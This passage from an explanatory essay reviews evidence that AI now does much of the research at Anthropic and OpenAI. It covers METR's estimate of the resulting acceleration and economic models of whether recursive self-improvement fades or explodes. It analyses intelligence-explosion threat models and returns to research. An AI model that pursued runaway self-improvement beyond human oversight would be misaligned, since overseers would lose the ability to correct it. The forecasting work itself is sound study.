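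None of the 62 tasks reached level 5. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it sorted its coding agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The amount of text is a crude measure here, since a decision about what to work on for the next three months may fit into one sentence.

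### Anthropic's measures

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this as the share of lines merged into production that the company's software can attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the software misses some lines and the remainder includes code that no person typed either. But the measure counts a line that prints a message the same as a line that makes training more stable.

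Anthropic published a broader measure in September, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, and more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above.

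To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific kinds of task at the bottom. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude then assigned the level. The share that Claude led was 1 percent in March, then 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent in the following months.

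Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated how much work the company's models do, and Anthropic checked those ratings against ratings by its staff. According to Globaia, Claude and the staff chose the same level 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35 percent of the time, so the levels themselves are vague.

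Rating errors could inflate the 26 percent figure because about two thirds of the work was at level 3, just below the cutoff. If the rater placed one in ten of those tasks a level too high, that would add about seven percentage points. Such errors make the exact figure for August less certain, but they are much too small to explain the rise from 1 to 26 percent, unless the rater's standards drifted over that period.

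### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. The excluded tasks probably include many open-ended research tasks, for which success is hardest to define. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July, but the writer Ramez Naam reads its results on real research tasks as flat.

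OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day and doesn't establish that research is 3.1 times as productive. If an agent works on a bug all night, those hours count whether or not it fixes the bug.

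### Tasks with a clear score

Models do best where a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code for training a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

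Anthropic warns that the factor depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Nobody had spent years optimising this code, whereas Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini's code before AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The test is still useful for comparing models, because they all start from the same code.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried agents on a whole research project whose results could be scored. The agents worked on a question from AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model trains on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and the aim is for it to outperform the weak model. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 percent, for example, a method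 that brought the strong model to 70 percent would recover half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings, and recovered 97 percent. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. With the made-up figures above, the people would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents 79.4 percent.

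The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours on it, although at around $22 an hour they were probably cheaper. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on its practice tasks largely failed to carry over to other benchmarks. Something similar may have happened here, because agents that can try many methods against one score will find some that suit that particular setting.

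### Tasks that need judgement

Most research decisions have no such score. Anthropic tried to test models on them using records of real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Various models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done.

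At moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would beat the researcher about 42 percent of the time. A researcher who could tell when to ask the model would still benefit, but much of the difficulty is knowing when one is about to take a detour.

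Models also fell short in a test outside the laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Why doing most of the tasks doesn't speed up research as much

Suppose an experiment takes ten days: four to write and debug the code, four to wait for the training run, and two to decide what to try and interpret the outcome. Coding makes up 16 of the 20 small tasks involved. If an agent takes over the coding and does it eight times as fast, it does 80 percent of the tasks, but the experiment still takes six and a half days, a 54 percent increase in pace. If the coding took no time, the increase would be 67 percent.

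Researchers can run other experiments while they wait, until the computers are full. OpenAI's computers seem to be full already. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for safety reasons, and the computing power used for one type of training on Astra fell by 59 percent within a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other work waiting, so agents that write experiments faster will partly lengthen the queue.

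People can become the bottleneck too. Anthropic reports that as Claude wrote more code, reviewing it began to hold up the work, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Claude has started to help with reviewing. In a test, its automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

Some of the additional output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The errors became a thousand times rarer. But Anthropic would not have assigned someone to this for four years, so the fixes did not advance its research by four years.

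The same effect probably explains much of Anthropic's most striking number. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic calls almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered what this implies about the pace of research. If every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half of an engineer's time, then even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code. To get a factor of eight, coding would have had to take up at least seven eighths of the time. It is more likely that engineers now produce more code for each result. (Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his own conclusions.)

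Staff surveys don't settle how much AI increases researchers' output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were asked.

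Even if a productivity figure is correct, it has to be converted into a pace of progress, and estimates of the conversion differ widely. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as people working about 40 times as fast, but guesses that about 5 times as fast would be enough.

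### An outside estimate of the pace

The most direct evidence about pace comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay for this. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

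METR tracked the progress of Anthropic's models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for what the index might miss, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3.

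METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. That share is a very uncertain guess, because Anthropic without Claude is not available for comparison. If it is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, according to a calculation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Globaia reports. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

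Anthropic's estimates had been lower but were rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Anthropic reported in the Opus card that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. This is consistent with METR's figures, which put AI's own contribution below a factor of two. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

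As thezvi points out, the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Besides changing the estimate, the internal models make that reading harder to maintain. When METR added models from other laboratories, however, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its competitors, although those competitors' earlier models may also have been better adapted to the benchmarks.

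The index also measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Models have improved most at such tasks, so the index may overstate general progress. And the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and a company doesn't progress 12 times as fast just because its employees do some of their work 12 times as fast.

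Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

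## Whether improvement speeds up or fades: arguments and models, 2008 to 2026

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at one laboratory, the pace could double again, level off or fall back. In late 2008, when no laboratory had such figures, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this kind of question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts, later collected in a volume by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues, cover brain emulation, the history of life, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart and EURISKO, which the two men interpreted in opposite ways.

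### Two readings of EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built. He thought its progress faded because it wasn't capable enough. It changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, so each success led to too few others. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each atom that splits causes an average of 0.9 others to split, but at 1.1 it grows until something stops it. In a much more capable program, each success might lead to more than one other on average.

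According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he held that a process able to make significant progress on other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for a sudden explosion in ability) when applied to itself. He expected few cases in between, because steady progress at a human pace would require the difficulty of further improvements to rise at exactly the right rate. One reader objected that this argument is convincing only if nothing else in the process slows improvement.

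Lenat's own explanation was that program design is overrated and that sooner or later somebody has to supply the knowledge. Hanson found this plausible. Lenat's team had worked on Cyc this way, changing the code only when a new fact wouldn't fit. If Hanson was right, a single clever program gains little by redesigning itself, because knowledge accumulates slowly and mostly comes from outside. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. One objection to Hanson's view was that if knowledge mattered that much, other serious AI projects should have been eager to import Cyc's, and they weren't.

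EURISKO can't settle the disagreement, because both readings predict that a program with so little knowledge and ability would stop improving. LessWrong's history of the program slightly favours Hanson, since it says EURISKO's great limitation was that someone had to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every field. Neither man could inspect the code at the time. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reports no known confirmation of Lenat's results and no known serious attempt at one.

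In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem so that evidence could bear on it. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability one gains by using thinking ability to improve the thinker. He considered evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer hardware, and proposed that people on each side write down their assumed curve of returns, so that they could use history to rule some curves out. He presented these as open questions that had received little attention.

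### A model with two exponents

Economists already had a formula for returns of this kind, which they used for innovation in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to software efficiency A, which measures how much AI work the same computers can do:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. At λ = 0.7, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 62 percent, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software improves. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless research input rises too.

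When people do the research, E grows as companies hire more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress speeds up and below 1 when it slows down.

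With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling of A takes 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as long as the one before. With λ = 1.2, it takes 2^(−0.2) = 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time is:

| Doublings of A | Increase in A | r = 0.7 (years) | r = 1 (years) | r = 1.2 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
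| 20 | about 1 million times | 273 | 20 | 7.2 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

Good's "unquestionably" amounts to assuming the last column.

The model partly supports Yudkowsky, because progress stays steady only at exactly r = 1, eventually fading below that value and exploding above it. But near r = 1, the difference takes years to show. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 10 years at r = 1, 11.7 at r = 0.95 and 8.6 at r = 1.05. Progress would look steady at all three values, so "human-scale progress" can last for a decade over a wider range of r than he suggested.

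### Why nothing follows the last column to its end

An infinite increase in 7.7 years is impossible because computers have physical limits. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before it does.

The time each round of improvement takes is another limit, and it may matter sooner. At r = 1.2, the twelfth doubling and all later ones would each take less than three months, and the fortieth would take a day and a half. A single long training run already takes about three months or more. Laboratories can train a finished model further, which is quicker than training a new one, but each round still takes some time.

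In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this changes the mathematics. A system can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough. Larger gains per trip are not enough. For example, a system that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on grows 310-fold in a year, while one that stays at 10 percent triples. The first system grows faster than exponentially, but its size is still finite after any number of months.

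The distinction matters for forecasting, because fitting a curve that reaches infinity to a few rising growth rates gives a date for an event that can't happen. It may not matter much to people living through the change, since a 310-fold improvement in a year would be dramatic enough. Ord recommends measuring the time per trip as carefully as the gain per trip.

### What history suggests about r

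Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. If progress is steady, A doubles r times each time research input doubles. So they need two growth rates, one for software efficiency and one for research input.

In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI. They measured research input by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a loop that fades.

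The central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues combine them with an estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency every four and a half months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Reaching that speed requires r to stay constant while software becomes about 360 times as efficient on the same computers, and no other obstacle to appear.

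The λ value of 1.40 is itself a reason for doubt, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if they sometimes duplicate each other's work. One likely explanation is that computing power grew quickly over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of r may attribute gains to researchers that additional computing made possible. If λ were 1, r would be about 0.99, and the predicted acceleration would disappear.

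Other errors could work in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds. The count of authors could bias the estimates in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields it includes. If more efficient training produces more capable models, it isn't clear how many researchers one smarter model is worth, since a thousand mediocre researchers may not replace one very good one. The assumption that E grows in proportion to A is straightforward for models that become cheaper to run, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable for models that become more able.

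Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also used historical data in 2025 to examine whether AI research could set off an explosion through software alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the finding that past software progress has not sustained its own acceleration without other feedback loops. This is compatible with r above 1, because better software would increase the number of AI researchers but does not increase the number of human ones.

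### Whether experiments need more computers

The table assumes that AI researchers have enough computing for their work, but that work consists largely of experiments, which use a lot of computing. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If twenty million AI researchers had to share the computing that a few thousand people use for experiments today, most of them would be waiting to run theirs.

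Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied in 2025 whether this would prevent an explosion. They looked at how companies divided their spending between researchers and computing as relative prices changed. Plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce computers if companies readily use more of one when the other gets expensive, but not if they need both in nearly fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the results depend on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data rule out an explosion.

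More efficient software doesn't remove this obstacle by itself. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the computing of a full training run, and a laboratory has enough computers for 1,000 such experiments a year. If the laboratory makes its software ten times as efficient and uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, an experiment at 1 percent of that scale still needs as much computing as before. The laboratory can still run only 1,000 a year. It could run 10,000 if experiments on models of the old size were good enough.

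The dispute is about whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and a large AI workforce might learn to do this better or find methods that need fewer experiments. But some of the most important improvements bring large gains only at large scale. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings only small gains when training uses little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in the main phase of training were worth a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

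If progress in algorithms depended on ever larger runs, the supply of chips would soon limit it. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their computing kept growing. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing would have a reason to look for algorithms that help small runs, as university groups do now. Nobody has tested this at a leading laboratory. A direct experiment would randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing, which would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

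### The part of the work that stays slow

Experiments are one example of a more general limit. If a share p of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Speeding up 80 percent of the work tenfold gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times the overall speed. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, the remaining fifth would keep the total below 5 times.

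| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When the AI does 80 percent of the work, making it ten times faster again hardly helps. Extending it to another 15 percent of the work roughly doubles the overall speed, even with the slower AI. The growth model therefore applies only after full automation. Before that, a loop can have r well above 1 and still be limited by the work that isn't automated, however easy improvements are to find.

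The shares can change, though. Automation may reach the slow tasks while the fast ones are speeding up, or researchers may reorganise the work so that it involves fewer slow tasks. In a model that includes both software and hardware, Davidson and several economists found that an explosion was possible despite such bottlenecks, provided automation spread quickly enough in both. No data exist on which research tasks will be automated last.

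The same arithmetic applies to the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls when the other algorithm accounts for most of the computing. They call this a growth spurt. Some components also have little room to improve. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent of the speed the chip allows, rewriting it can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training was a kernel improvement of this kind.

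### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

A group led by the METR researcher Tom Cunningham tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop from current data. They asked about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips, and avoided the loosely used term "recursive self-improvement".

Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop, measuring ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index:

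1. A new model scores one point higher. Researchers who use it get more done, which raises research effort by some percentage x.
2. Additional effort makes software more efficient. Historically, effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1, so efficiency also rises by x percent.
3. More efficient software makes the next model more capable. Across past models, doubling the effective training compute has added about 4.5 points.

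The third step means that an x percent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065x points. For a one-point gain to lead to at least one more point, it has to raise efficiency by at least about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. For the gain in output, they use the factor of four from Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below 15 percent, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

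In a loop this strong, one point gained from outside the loop, for example from more chips, would produce about 0.6 of a point more, which would produce another 0.35 or so, and so on. The total, including the first point, would be about 2.4 points. Feedback can therefore more than double the progress that comes from other sources, yet still fade as soon as those sources stop contributing.

Both figures in the comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent are uncertain. The survey figure of 9 percent is probably too high, is for a different model, and refers to what people get done, when people are only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of the total, as an estimate of salary costs suggests, 9 percent shrinks to about 3. But the threshold could be lower too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they also list a recent estimate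 of ten times for the whole process of developing a model. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7 percent, which the loop would already have passed.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If, hypothetically, output doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the latest models would be adding 19 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns probably are increasing. Besides the surveys, they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the agents' work, though it measures spending on an input rather than the agents' output.

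The best evidence against a self-sustaining loop comes from a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Researchers at METR interviewed contributors and estimated that a further 1 percent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements for much less, but its gains nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while people who kept working kept finding more. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, where agents quickly strip the low branches. AM and the self-editing coding agents also made many of their gains early. However, the agent's results come from a single run, and a newer model might achieve larger gains.

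Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might get rapidly better at optimising code, mathematics and other tasks with quick, reliable tests, and feed those gains back into AI research, without improving much at work that is harder to check. Progress inside the laboratories could then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. There is also a slower feedback loop through the wider economy, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could keep progress going where software alone would fade, but it could also break down for reasons unrelated to AI, such as local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

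In a note for METR (2026), two of the group described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They considered arguments that acceleration would end early, found none overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A warning from 22 authors

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026, and Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require growth to infinity.

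One estimate of the possible size of an automated workforce starts with OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for what might take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 to 200 million. The estimate assumes that systems as good as top researchers would be no more expensive to run than today's models, and it leaves no computing for customers. Even a workforce a hundred times smaller would far outnumber the thousands of people now at the leading laboratories.

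Such a workforce could cause an explosion only if its work overcame diminishing returns, limits on computing and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. Chan and colleagues judge that the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, that the evidence on computing, data and automation is mixed or indirect, and that evidence on slow processes is missing. Data may be a smaller problem for AI research than for other fields, because an agent can test a change to training code and see at once whether it helped, while in biology it would often have to wait for laboratory experiments.

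They conclude that an explosion is possible, which is a modest and well-supported claim, and that the stakes justify preparing for it. They also write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion, but they rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent evidence of it. They ask governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues want the same figures, because without them nobody can estimate r much better than now.

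### How much the date depends on luck

Progress is smooth in all these models, although improvements come as separate ideas at irregular times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) instead models ideas as arriving at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, with each idea multiplying A by some factor above 1. The exponent ε corresponds to λ − β, so the process explodes if ε is positive. The paper calls it a "Good process", after I. J. Good.

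Suppose each idea improves A by 10 percent, the first takes a month on average, and ε is 0.2. The average wait then shrinks by about 2 percent with each idea, and the waits add up to 53 months on average. Luck typically changes the total by only about five months either way, because fast and slow ideas largely cancel out. Halving ε to 0.1 raises the average total to 105 months. A forecaster who knew ε exactly could therefore predict the date fairly well, but a small error in ε matters far more than luck.

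If the parameters and the current rate of ideas are known, the past doesn't help predict the time remaining until the explosion. That time, divided by the current average wait for the next idea, has the same distribution whatever happened before. A laboratory that has just had a lucky year is closer to the explosion only because its ideas now come faster.

Nobody knows ε, and the plausible range includes values barely above zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows that in this case, even if an explosion were certain, the chance of waiting longer than t would fall only in proportion to 1/t for long waits. If 100 years is long enough for this rule to apply, waiting more than 200 years would be about half as likely as waiting more than 100. The average waiting time is therefore infinite, although the median may be short.
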